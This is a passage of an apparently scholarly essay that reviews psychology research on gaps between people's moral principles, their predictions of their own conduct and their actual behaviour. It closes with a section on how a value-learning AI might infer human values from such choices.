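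If all three can be counted in the same units, the gap between principle and conduct splits into two parts:

should − did = (should − would) + (would − did)

When people predict that they will behave worse than they say they should, they foresee falling short of their principles. If they then behave even worse than they predicted, they did not foresee that additional shortfall.

### Children and stickers

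Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, measured children's judgements, predictions and behaviour about sharing. The children were aged 3 to 8 and took part at the Boston Museum of Science. Each child received four scented stickers in a favourite colour. The experimenter told some children that the stickers were theirs and they could share any number with another child who would visit later. Other children said how many they should share. In a second study, a new group predicted how many they would share if they had the chance.

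| Age | Should share | Would share | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

Even the youngest children said they should share about half of their stickers, but they gave an eighth. The children who made predictions also expected to give less than half. Going by the averages, the youngest foresaw about two thirds of the gap between what they said they should give and what they gave, and the 5- and 6-year-olds foresaw about three quarters.

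The younger children expected to keep most of the stickers, which makes it hard to attribute their selfishness to self-deception. People who hide their selfishness from themselves shouldn't be able to predict it. A child who wanted to think well of herself could have predicted that she would share two stickers, and believed it, without giving any up. The forecasts also count against overpowered integrity, because these children apparently never intended to share equally. They weren't trying very hard to look good either, since they told an experimenter their predictions.

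The children could still have deceived themselves by not comparing their conduct with their standard. No child in Boston answered both the "should" and the "would" question, so a child who predicted that she would share one sticker may not have thought about how many she should share.

The forecasts may also have been less accurate than they look. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between predicted and actual sharing at any age, but only about ten of the youngest children had real stickers to share. At every age the forecast was somewhat higher than the amount given. Across the three age groups combined, children overestimated their sharing by about a third of a sticker on average (p ≈ 0.10), which is weak evidence that they were slightly too optimistic.

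Smith and colleagues also tested whether young children lack the self-control to share. In one game, children had to say "night" when they saw a sun and "day" when they saw a moon. Those who did well shared more, but they were also older, and the relationship practically disappeared once the researchers took age into account.

They conclude that children know the norm at 3 and give it more weight as they grow up. They note that older children more often explained their sharing in terms of fairness or kindness, while younger ones said things like "I want to keep them all". But the children gave these reasons after sharing, and a child who has just given away two stickers will naturally say it was fair, whatever made her do it. Some of the younger children may also have thought sharing was exemplary but not required, to use Sie's distinction, especially as the experimenter had told them the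 stickers were theirs.

The children were much worse at predicting each other's giving. The 3- and 4-year-olds guessed that another child had left them an average of 2.82 of four stickers, but children their age gave an average of 0.50. This may have been wishful thinking, since the children guessing stood to receive the stickers.

### Adults who overestimate their own generosity

Adults tend to make the opposite mistake. Most people think they are kinder than their peers, which could mean that they are too cynical about others or too flattering about themselves. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou*", compared both kinds of forecast with what people did. The participants consistently overestimated their own generosity and were considerably more accurate about others. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives figures from three of these comparisons:

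| Act | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Students overestimated their own rate of cooperation by 23 percentage points and other people's by 3. For buying daffodils, they overestimated their own rate by 40 points and other people's by 13. If the students who made the daffodil forecasts were the same ones who later had the chance to buy, at least 40% of them predicted a purchase they didn't make.

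Epley and Dunning attribute part of the difference to base rates (how often people in general do something), which people readily use to predict others but are unwilling to apply to themselves. In a later experiment that Dunning describes, students imagined seeing a research assistant spill a box of puzzle pieces. They thought they would be about 90% likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three, but expected other people's helping to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. In the real situation, helping fell from 50% to 23%. The students overestimated how helpful others would be but were roughly right about how much being in a group would reduce helping, an effect entirely missing from their predictions about themselves.

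People's forecasts of their own behavior still help distinguish those who will act from those who won't. In one of Dunning's voting studies, people who said they would vote were more likely to do so than people who said they wouldn't (a correlation of 0.51), even though many more people said they would vote than did. But peers who knew just five facts about a person's view of the election predicted whether that person would vote nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.48.

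Dunning also reports a study of children at a summer school on Mallorca, who predicted how many sweets they would donate and had the chance to donate a week later. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many. From this, we would expect the Boston children to have been too optimistic. The samples were small, so they may have been. But they could also see and smell the stickers when they made their forecasts, which probably made it easier to foresee wanting to keep them.

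### Imagined and real pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, tested how far people's imagined choices match their real ones when money is at stake. They gave 20 participants £20 each and told them that another person would receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 on each shock to weaken it, and £1 prevented it altogether. At the end, a random multiplier could turn whatever they had left into as much as £200. They met the other person, felt a mild shock themselves, and watched what they believed was live video of the other person's hand. (The films were recorded earlier, and the researchers excluded people who doubted the set-up.)

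These participants kept an average of £12.52. A separate group of 26 people, who read a short description and imagined making the choice, said they would keep an average of £1.53. Every participant with real money kept some of it, while 7% of those who imagined the choice said they would keep any.

The wording of the question may explain part of this difference. The written version asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money, which invites an all-or-nothing answer. If two of the 26 people had kept all £20 and the other 24 had kept nothing, the average kept would have been £1.54, with the same standard deviation as FeldmanHall and colleagues report, so people probably did answer that way. Someone who would really have spent £12 and kept £8 may well have answered that they would stop the shocks.

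The way the question was put can't explain everything. In another imaginary version, people worked through all 20 shocks one at a time, and in a third, they also met the other person and felt the sample shock. The third group kept significantly more money than the second, though both had the same options. Its imagined choices were also very close to the real ones, but with only 15 people in that group and 20 in the real-money group, the comparison could easily have missed a true difference of about £3 in either direction.

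When a situation is described with little detail, people therefore seem to give answers close to their principles, even when asked what they would do. Adding detail brings their answers closer to their conduct. But that conduct doesn't show that their principles had no effect, since people with real money at stake still gave up about 37p per shock on average to spare a stranger pain.

FeldmanHall and colleagues described the task to a separate group of 88 people, and 74% wrongly expected participants to protect the other person more when the choice was real than when it was imaginary. People evidently don't always predict others' behavior better than their own, at least when they have to judge how a real temptation differs from an imagined one.

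### People who behave better than they predict

In a Toronto study, *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) found an error in the opposite direction. Students had to solve 15 tedious arithmetic problems and would earn $5 if they got at least ten right. The experimenter told them that a software glitch made the answer appear if they pressed the space bar, and that nobody could know whether they had pressed it. Another group saw the same problems one by one and predicted whether they would look at each answer.

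The forecasters expected to cheat on 4.82 problems on average. The students who took the test cheated on only 0.96.

Teper and colleagues think the forecasters failed to anticipate how they would feel, because imagining the test doesn't produce the unease that would stop a person from pressing the key. All the students wore sensors, and those facing the real temptation had stronger bodily reactions than the forecasters. Stronger reactions on two of the three measures went with less cheating, actual or predicted.

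The physical evidence is suggestive at best. One of those two measures was how often the skin briefly conducted electricity better, which happens when people sweat. On this measure, students who took the test with no opportunity to cheat did not differ significantly from the tempted students, so some of the response may have come from doing arithmetic. Students who looked up the answers also had less arithmetic to do, which could have kept them calmer.

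Other explanations rely less on emotion. The problems were simple, so many students could earn the $5 honestly, but the forecasters didn't solve them and may have overestimated how much help they would need. The forecasters could also take for granted that cheating was undetectable, while students wearing electrodes at a laboratory computer might have been less sure.

The basic result has held up, however. Bø and Sjåstad (2024), in *Revisiting the moral forecasting error*, repeated the arithmetic task in preregistered online experiments with 1,839 Canadians and 1,381 Americans. In both countries, people predicted far more cheating than took place, by 0.69 and 0.72 standard deviations.

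But Bø and Sjåstad did not find the error in a different test of honesty, the "mind game". In the usual version, people silently guess the outcome of a die roll and then report whether they guessed correctly, so nobody can tell whether a particular person lied. Players don't need help with arithmetic and have little reason to fear getting caught. The absence of the error fits the unemotional explanations well, but lying about a guess may also arouse less feeling than looking up an answer.

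Teper and colleagues reconcile their findings with Epley and Dunning's by suggesting that the emotions people fail to foresee sometimes encourage moral behaviour and sometimes undermine it. This is possible, but it doesn't let us predict which way a forecast will be wrong. People may instead overestimate how much they will do. Buying a daffodil and pressing a key to cheat both take effort, while doing nothing is selfish in the first case and honest in the second. This would explain why people overestimate both their buying and their cheating, but not the error in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating takes no more effort than betraying.

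In both kinds of study, people thought better of themselves than of others. Bø and Sjåstad's participants expected others to cheat much more than they themselves would. Since they had overestimated their own cheating, their forecasts about others must have been even less accurate. In the daffodil study, people were too optimistic about everybody, so their lower expectations of others were more accurate. Dunning's advice to predict our own behaviour by asking what others would do is therefore good only when people are generally too optimistic.

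### Asking about an ideal world first

The wording of a question affects whether people report a principle or a forecast. Tanner and Carlson (2009), in *Unrealistically Optimistic Consumers*, asked some people how often they would exercise in the coming week and others how often they would exercise "in an ideal world". The answers did not differ. But people who answered the ideal-world question first gave more realistic answers when then asked about the coming week.

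Tanner and Carlson's explanation is that people start by assuming they will behave ideally and then look for facts that support this. For example, a man asked how much he will exercise next week thinks of his gym membership and his free Tuesday evening, and forgets that he was tired every evening last week. If he has already described an ideal week, he notices that next week will fall short of it.

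The ordinary forecasts were much too high. In one experiment, according to Duke University's announcement *Second, more realistic estimate can reduce planning and purchasing errors* (2009), people planned to exercise 4.48 times in two weeks and later reported 3.38 sessions. The participants reported the lower figure themselves, so the true gap may have been larger.

People might also lower their second answer just because they assume someone who asks two questions wants two different answers. That would lower the average without making anyone think harder. Tanner's dissertation (2008), which covers ten studies, gives some evidence against this explanation. After answering the ideal-world question, people had more realistic thoughts, and their forecasts better reflected their past behaviour and predicted their later behaviour more accurately.

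Exercise is only loosely a moral matter, and the method might make forecasts worse where people are already too pessimistic, for example if describing an ideal test-taker led students to predict even more cheating. Bø and Sjåstad tested a different intervention to correct the error among their American participants, and it had practically no effect (0.01 standard deviations).

Wording also matters when nobody has to act. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people read 24 dilemmas. Some judged whether an act was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. How close they were to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they called acceptable. A man might think it equally wrong to sacrifice his brother or a stranger but know he could never sacrifice his brother, so his answer to one question would be a poor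 guide to his answer to the other.

### What each measurement is good for

A person's stated principle is evidence of the standard she recognizes, but weak evidence of how much she will give up for it. In Boston, the oldest children's answers to the "should" question were only slightly higher than the youngest children's, but the oldest shared more than three times as many stickers.

Conduct is better evidence of how much weight a person gives the principle against other things, but only under the conditions in which the person acted. Someone who spends 37p to weaken a shock when each pound she keeps might become ten could well spend more if the money were worth less to her. We also can't tell from her conduct alone whether she thinks she did wrong.

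People's forecasts are most useful for explaining a gap between what they say is right and what they do. If Dana says the coin should decide but predicts that she would ignore it if she lost, she isn't deceiving herself about her conduct. If she predicts that she would obey it and then doesn't, she may have been sincerely too optimistic, or she may have said what sounded good. An admission of selfishness is usually more believable than a promise of generosity, since people have less to gain from it, but the Toronto students show that it can still be wrong. Self-forecasts are unreliable for estimating how many people will do the right thing unless we know from similar cases which way people tend to err.

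If Dana were asked to predict her choice just before flipping the coin and said she would obey it, she might feel bound to do so, and the experiment would then measure whether she keeps her word. Smith and colleagues avoided this by asking some children what they would do and observing what others did. They could therefore compare only group averages, and could not tell whether any particular child had foreseen what she would do.

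## Whether reflection and reminders close the gap

Batson's mirror studies suggested that people can close the gap between principle and conduct by behaving better or by lowering their standards. But a mirror is only a brief reminder. If careful thought brings conduct into line with principle, we would expect the effect to be clearest among professional ethicists.

### Ethics professors

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethicists with 208 philosophers who work on other subjects and 167 professors from other departments. In 2009 they wrote to 980 professors at universities in five US states, and 58% replied. According to an earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), the professors rated various acts from 1 (very morally bad) to 9 (very morally good) before answering questions about their own behaviour,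 and the online version had no button for going back to change a rating.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Rated giving 10% of income to charity as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Average share of income given in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
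| Rated not being a registered organ donor as bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Had a donor symbol on their driving licence | 68% | 65% | 69% |

The ethicists had the strictest views on all three subjects, but they didn't behave noticeably better. When Schwitzgebel and Rust gave professors one point for each of seven good behaviours, the three groups averaged 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5.

The meat result rests on one dinner per person, which is too little data to distinguish a modest effect of moral opinion from no effect. Among professors outside philosophy, 23% of those who condemned eating meat had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 51% of the rest. If 60% of these professors had condemned it, the same share as among ethicists, and people with each opinion had still eaten meat at the same rates, about 34% would have eaten it. That is close to the ethicists' 37%. The difference between the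 ethicists and the professors outside philosophy was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from ethicists eating meat about 2 percentage points more often to 18 points less often.

The professors also estimated how many meals with meat they ate each week. Women ate less meat and made up a smaller share of the philosophers, so it is better to compare men and women separately. Male ethicists reported 4.9 meals with meat a week, and men outside philosophy reported 6.4. Female ethicists reported 2.6, and women outside philosophy reported 3.9. Philosophers who don't work on ethics reported almost the same as the ethicists (5.1 for men and 2.5 for women), although fewer of them thought eating meat was bad. Philosophers may eat less meat than other professors, but specializing in ethics doesn't seem to make any further difference.

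These results depend on what professors said about themselves. To detect flattering answers, Schwitzgebel and Rust often asked a general question that was easy to fudge, then a specific one that was harder to fudge. Of those who claimed to eat meat once a week, 21% said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, when the figure should have been 14% at most. The three groups underreported to about the same extent.

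The researchers also sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students. Of 122 professors who received all three and claimed to answer every student email, only 31% answered them all, though some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognized. Professors who thought it was bad to ignore students' emails answered 63% of the messages, and those who didn't answered 61%.

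### Whether the view follows the vote

A strong link between a person's opinions and behaviour could mean that she lives by her principles or that she has chosen principles to suit her life. The results on voting could be read either way. Ethicists who thought more highly of voting voted more often, according to state records, with a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.01 among professors outside philosophy. Yet ethicists, other philosophers and professors outside philosophy all voted about equally often, roughly 1.1 times a year.

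Schwitzgebel and Rust think the simplest explanation is that reflection brought the ethicists' opinions into line with their voting habits. If their opinions had changed their habits instead, ethicists with strong views about voting should have voted more than comparable people, and those with weak views less. Ethicists' voting should then have varied more than other people's, but it varied about as much.

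However, a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only 13% of the variation in voting. If the ethicists' opinions had added that much variation to their voting, the standard deviation would have been about 0.225, which is 7% higher than the 0.21 of professors outside philosophy. The ethicists' actual standard deviation was 0.22, so the records can't show whether they adjusted their opinions to their voting or their voting to their opinions.

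Ethicists' opinions about charity were the least closely related to their behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked professors what percentage of income the typical professor should give away and what percentage they gave. The correlation between the two answers was 0.62 for professors outside philosophy but only 0.33 for ethicists. Excluding those who answered zero, ethicists thought the typical professor should give 5.9% and reported giving 3.7%, while professors outside philosophy thought 4.8% was right and reported giving 3.6%.

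A larger gap of this kind doesn't necessarily indicate worse character. Someone who gives 3% of her income to charity and says 3% is the right amount has no gap, but she may have chosen that principle because she already met it. An ethicist who gives 3% and says 6% is right may have resisted the temptation to lower her standard. Schwitzgebel and Rust call this possibility "motivationally ineffectual discovery", meaning that reflection leads people to moral truths that don't affect what they do. It fits the results for charity better than those for other issues. Across all the issues, ethicists were neither more nor less consistent than other professors.

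A small incentive to be charitable didn't make the ethicists more likely to reply to a questionnaire. The researchers promised half of the professors that they would give $10 to charity for a completed questionnaire. The promise raised the response rate of other philosophers from 59% to 67%, but 59% of ethicists replied with or without it.

Comparing professions can't show how reflection affects any one person. Perhaps people who find it hard to be good without a reason are drawn to ethics, and studying it brings them up to average. Or ethicists might think mostly about abstract or political questions that have little to do with their own lives. Schwitzgebel and Rust accept that reflection could still improve conduct under either explanation.

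### The German-language repetition

Schwitzgebel and Rust note in *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2016) that they had led every quantitative study of ethicists' behavior published until then. In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published an independent replication with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on most issues. This time their views weren't consistently stricter, and were more lenient on some issues. Meat was the exception, as ethicists condemned eating it more often and reported eating less of it.

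Klugman, who teaches bioethics, points out in *Are ethicists more or less ethical* that this second survey didn't check any answers independently. That leaves its one positive result open to doubt, because people who condemn eating meat have more reason to hide that they eat it. Klugman also objects that both surveys ignored people's circumstances. A professor who believes in calling his mother may have lost her, and US rules made it practically illegal for gay men to give blood. But the American questionnaire allowed for both cases. People whose mothers had died were asked to answer for the last two years of their mothers' lives, and people could say that they weren't eligible to give blood.

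His point that neither survey asked people why they fell short of their own standards is better supported. An ethicist who thinks eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway could be weak-willed, could have decided that it is only a small wrong, or could be doing what her colleagues do.

### Aiming to be about as good as everyone else

In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel (2018) develops the last of these explanations. He proposes that most people notice how their peers behave and try to be about as good, rather than trying to be good by any fixed standard.

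He imagines Max, an ethics professor who tells his class that the arguments for vegetarianism are sound, rebuts every objection, and then eats a cheeseburger in the cafeteria. This makes sense if Max is aiming to be morally average. He has discovered that eating meat is wrong, but most people around him still eat it, so he thinks a little less of everyone, including himself, and keeps eating it too, which leaves the gap between his principle and his conduct as it was.

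If ethicists follow the example of the philosophers they work with, they should eat about as much meat as those philosophers do, whatever they think of eating it. One detail of the American survey fits this idea well, since the two groups' weekly figures were almost identical. But the figures would also be similar if people who eat less meat are more likely to become philosophers of any kind.

Schwitzgebel draws his main evidence from experiments on following the crowd. In Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors steal pieces of fossil wood, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues put different signs at the start of the paths. Of the visitors who read a request not to take wood, 1.7% took some, compared with 8% of those who read that many past visitors had taken it. Information about other people's behaviour clearly mattered, but Schwitzgebel points out that 92%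 of the visitors who read it still left the wood alone. Most of them may have been following a fixed rule against stealing.

Visitors might also have changed their minds about the rule. Someone who reads that many people take wood could conclude that the community doesn't consider this very bad. He would then be changing his principle because of what others do, whereas Max still believes that eating meat is wrong.

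Another objection is that most people already think they are morally better than average. If they were aiming for the middle, they could save effort by behaving worse until they no longer thought they were better than their peers. Schwitzgebel could reply that people judge themselves leniently, so behaviour that feels slightly above average is actually close to average. But this reply makes the theory harder to test, because most people's behaviour will be close to average whatever they are aiming for.

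To test the theory, we need to see what people do when they learn that they were wrong about their peers. Studies of household energy use come close to this. People who learn that they use more energy than their neighbours tend to cut down, and there is some evidence that those who learn that they use less begin to use more, as we would expect if they were aiming for the middle. But a household that uses a little more electricity may not think it is doing anything wrong, so these findings may not extend to moral conduct.

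Schwitzgebel also appeals to moral licensing, the idea that people who have just been good allow themselves to be worse. In one experiment, people who chose products from an environmentally friendly shop were afterwards less generous and more willing to lie for money. The evidence for licensing has since weakened. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected in two ways for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One correction gave an effect of 0.18 standard deviations and the other gave one slightly below zero. In the largest of the online coin studies, people who had just learned that they were unusually moral were a little more likely to use the coin or take the long task, the opposite of what licensing predicts. Schwitzgebel presents the theory as a conjecture.

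### A class on eating meat

Surveys of professors compare people who chose different careers, whereas experiments can randomly assign people to hear a moral argument. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the direct evidence on ethics classes and found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on student donations. They suggested no overall effect, but he thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

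Schwitzgebel later ran a controlled study with the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, published as *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article on their topic, could watch a related video, and met in small groups for a 50-minute discussion. The charity group served as the control, since its members also read and discussed a moral argument, but not one about food.

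The researchers then examined campus dining receipts for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate. Meat fell from 52% to 45% of purchases in the group that had studied the ethics of eating it, and stayed at 52% in the control group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, an early news report on the study, adds that there was no sign of a rebound in the two months of data the researchers had.

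After the class, students in the meat group were also more likely to agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical (43%, compared with 29% in the control group). Meat purchases fell by about 7 percentage points, which is the drop we would expect if the class had persuaded an extra 14% of students and all of them had stopped buying meat. More probably, some students made a large change and others, including students who had already disapproved of factory farming, bought meat a little less often.

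This result is compatible with the American survey, in which years of moral philosophy seemed to make little difference. The class reduced meat purchases by 7 points, and the ethicists were 8 points less likely than professors outside philosophy to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. A difference of this size is much easier to detect in receipts covering many meals per student, before and after the class, than in a survey about one dinner. The survey therefore doesn't show that moral arguments have no effect on what philosophers eat.

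According to the manuscript of the 2020 study, it is unclear which part of the teaching changed what students bought. A video might disgust people without convincing them of anything. The discussion also let students hear what their classmates thought. If Schwitzgebel is right that people aim to be about as moral as their peers, hearing that several classmates were thinking of giving up meat could matter more than anything in the reading.

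In a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discuss it in small groups. To isolate the effect of film, they also showed half of the students footage from factory farms. Students again ate less meat afterwards. Because every student read Rachels, though, the design cannot isolate the effect of the argument. That would require a group that discussed meat without reading any case against it.

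Buying less meat was also fairly easy for these students, who could choose something else at the same counter without anyone having to know. Donating a tenth of one's income is harder, and so is abiding by a coin toss one has just lost. The class is good evidence that instruction can change everyday choices, but it doesn't show how much the students would have given up for their new opinion.

### Imagining the other person

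Many moral traditions recommend imagining oneself in another person's place, as the Golden Rule seems to require. In *As you would have them do unto you* (2003), Batson, Lishner and colleagues tested whether this makes people act more morally. In their first experiment, which used a version of Dana's choice, imagining oneself in the other participant's place did little to make people's decisions fairer.

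This is less surprising given what Dana would imagine. She and the other participant start out as equals, so when she puts herself in the other person's place, she finds someone who prefers the raffle task to the dull one, just as she does. The exercise reminds her how unpleasant the dull task would be without giving her a new reason to accept it.

Among participants who instead imagined how the other person felt, the share who gave themselves the better task without flipping a coin fell to 27%. Thinking about someone's feelings tends to arouse sympathy, and Batson counts acting from sympathy as altruism, not integrity. So people can come closer to doing what their principle recommends for reasons that have little to do with the principle.

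Imagining oneself in the other's place worked much better in the second experiment, in which participants began with a better deal than the other person and could change it so that both got the same. Of those who first imagined themselves in the other's place, 83% made the change, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Here the exercise does supply a reason to make the change, because someone who has an unearned advantage may not think much about it until she imagines starting without it.

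Being fair also required less sacrifice in the second experiment, since an equal share is better than a coin toss that might leave a person with nothing. That could explain why so many participants were fair overall, but not the difference between 83% and 38%, because both groups had the same options.

Batson later described the effects of perspective taking as limited. If the problem is that the Golden Rule starts from what we want for ourselves, another kind of imagining might work better. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another’s Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, contrasts the Golden Rule with the advice of the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who urged people to extend the concern they feel for those close to them to people further away. Following Mengzi, Dana could ask herself how she would divide the tasks if the other participant were her sister. Sie's bracelet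 example gives some reason to expect this to make a difference, since most people would find it awkward to claim a lucky find in front of a close friend.

### Speaking up for a rule, then remembering breaking it

Unlike these methods, a procedure that psychologists call induced hypocrisy directly confronts people with their own failures. A person first argues publicly for a rule she already accepts, then recalls occasions when she broke it. The procedure is based on the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict and look for a way to reduce the discomfort.

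The order of the steps matters to the theory. If Dana only remembered taking the better task, she could ease her discomfort by lowering her standard. That is harder just after she has told other people to be fair. Since she can't comfortably take back the principle or undo what she has done, the easiest way left to reduce the discomfort is to behave better now.

In a 1994 study of 72 sexually active students, Jeff Stone and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to follow a principle after advocating it and recalling their own failures to follow it. Some students made a video urging younger people to use condoms, some recalled times when they had failed to use one themselves, some did both, and the rest did neither. All of them could then buy condoms cheaply. Among those who did both, 83% bought some, compared with between a third and a half of each other group.

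If the four groups were equal in size, each had 18 students. Of those who both made a video and recalled their failures, 15 would have bought condoms, compared with 9 in the next-highest group. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.075 for this difference, so the case for combining the two steps is weaker than it looks from the percentages. If a few more of the students who only recalled their failures had bought condoms, the video would have looked unnecessary.

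In *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019) combined 29 published studies with nine unpublished ones and concluded that inducing hypocrisy changes both people's intentions and their behavior. Including unpublished studies helps because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. But nine may be a small share of the failures that were never written up, and research on moral licensing shows how much an average effect can shrink after a correction for this.

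Researchers are still investigating whether people need to argue for the rule at all. Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2024) describe their meta-analysis of the question, *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?*, as an initial investigation. If remembering their failures were enough to change people's conduct, it would be harder to defend the explanation that they change because they can't take back what they said.

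Neither making a video about condoms nor recalling past lapses teaches students much that they didn't already know. Many of those who bought condoms seem to have acted on a rule they had always accepted but often ignored. The procedure is therefore better evidence than the meat class that an endorsed principle can influence conduct once people have it in mind, since the meat class could have worked by changing students' opinions.

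Many of the students may only have wanted to stop feeling like hypocrites, and buying a few condoms is an easy way to do that. But May's point about guilt applies here too, because a student who saw nothing wrong with unprotected sex would have had much less to feel bad about.

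## What a value learner would infer from the experiments

A value learner that watched Batson's students would see which tasks they took but would have to work out why. To do this, it needs not only a reward function but also a choice model, which describes how people choose given what they want. A standard choice model is the logistic one that Yu and colleagues used for trades between money and shocks. Applied to Batson's students, it makes the probability of taking the better task

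P = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is how much more a person values the better task than the dull one. Solving for d gives ln(P/(1 − P)), so the learner can calculate it from how often people take the better task.

In 1997, 90% of the students who flipped the coin took the better task, which gives d = ln 9, or about 2.2. In front of the mirror, 50% did, which gives d = 0. Because d is relative to the randomness in people's choices, 2.2 could reflect a mild preference that people act on consistently or a strong one that they act on erratically. Either way, similar students seem to have a clear preference for the raffle task in the 1997 experiment and none in front of the mirror.

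The zero must be wrong, because a mirror doesn't make dull work more pleasant. If a model leaves out the coin, students who obeyed it look indifferent between the tasks. A better learner would use only the data from students who lost the toss, since they had to choose between the better task and fairness. About 80% of them overrode the coin in 1997, so the better task outweighed fairness by ln 4, or about 1.4. Hardly any seem to have done so in front of the mirror, which means fairness outweighed the better task there.

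The improved learner no longer infers that students enjoy dull work, but it still infers different values for students in a room with a mirror and students in a room without one. The mirror result may be a fluke, since Defever's larger experiment found no effect. But whenever a small change in the surroundings alters what people do, the learner has to determine whether the change altered their values, corrected a mistake, or gave them something else to care about, such as an audience.

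### Separating the three readings

To tell the three readings of Dana apart, the learner needs a reward function with room for more than one motive. A simple one is

U = tB + fF + aL

As before, t is how much Dana values getting the better task, and f is how much she values abiding by a fair toss. The variable a is how much she values looking fair to other people. B is 1 if she gets the better task, F is 1 if she abides by a fair toss, and L is 1 if she looks fair to others. Each is 0 otherwise.

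After losing a private coin toss, Dana can obey the result or override it and appear fair either way. Obeying is worth f + a, where f is the value Dana places on being fair and a is the value of appearing fair. Overriding is worth t + a, where t is the value of getting the better task. Because a is the same in both cases, overriding the coin shows only that t is larger than f. Dana may endorse fairness only for show, or may sincerely value it but value the better task more.

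Other conditions separate these two readings. Suppose that one version of Dana holds her principle for show, and looking fair is worth 3 to her. Suppose that another version is sincere and doesn't care how she looks. Abiding by a fair toss is worth 6 to her, and she expects to obey the coin whenever she flips it.

| Condition | Principle for show (f = 0, a = 3) | Sincere but outweighed (f = 6, a = 0) |
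|---|---|---|
| Private coin, slightly dull task (t = 4) | Flips and overrides a loss | Flips and obeys a loss |
| Private coin, very dull task (t = 10) | Flips and overrides a loss | Flips and overrides a loss |
| Private coin, task with shocks (t = 30) | Flips and overrides a loss | Takes the better task openly |
| Binding coin, and nobody learns who chose it (t = 10) | Takes the better task openly | Accepts the coin |

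The two Danas act alike only in the second row, which corresponds to Batson's standard experiment. Offering an anonymous binding coin even once could help the learner tell them apart, though how much depends on the probability it initially assigned to Dana being sincere. Suppose that 90% of sincere people would accept the binding coin, compared with 10% of those whose principle is for show. If the initial probability was 50%, seeing Dana accept would raise it to 90%. An initial probability of 10% would rise to 50%.

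Even when the coin flip is anonymous and binding, accepting it doesn't show whether Dana wants to be fair or wants to feel fair. If thinking well of herself is worth more than t/2 to her, she will accept the coin with nobody watching, even if she doesn't care about being fair.

A learner cannot use any of these choices to identify the third reading, in which Dana never held the principle as stated. If she thinks a toss is admirable but optional, and finds it as attractive as the sincere Dana does, then f is also 6 for her, and she makes the same choice in every row. To tell the two apart, a learner would have to ask Dana whether taking the better task without a toss is wrong.

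### Why more behaviour is not enough

The table assumes that Dana always picks the option that seems most valuable to her at the time. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without some assumption of this kind, her behaviour would not reveal her values at all. The paper describes a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

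Their theorem is that any reward function at all can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. For example, each of these explanations fits everything Dana does:

- She wants nothing, and simply acts this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and she is perfectly rational.
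- She wants the opposite of what she does at every moment, and she always picks the worst option.

These are absurd, but they predict her choices exactly as well as the idea that she values fairness and sometimes gives in to temptation. More data would not rule them out, even if the learner knew what Dana would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is therefore more troubling than Ng and Russell's result that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, because watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different situations removes most of the ambiguity Ng and Russell describe.

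Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, would not rule out the absurd explanations of Dana's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. Any full explanation of Dana must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation consists of that description plus a few lines, so it is among the simplest available.

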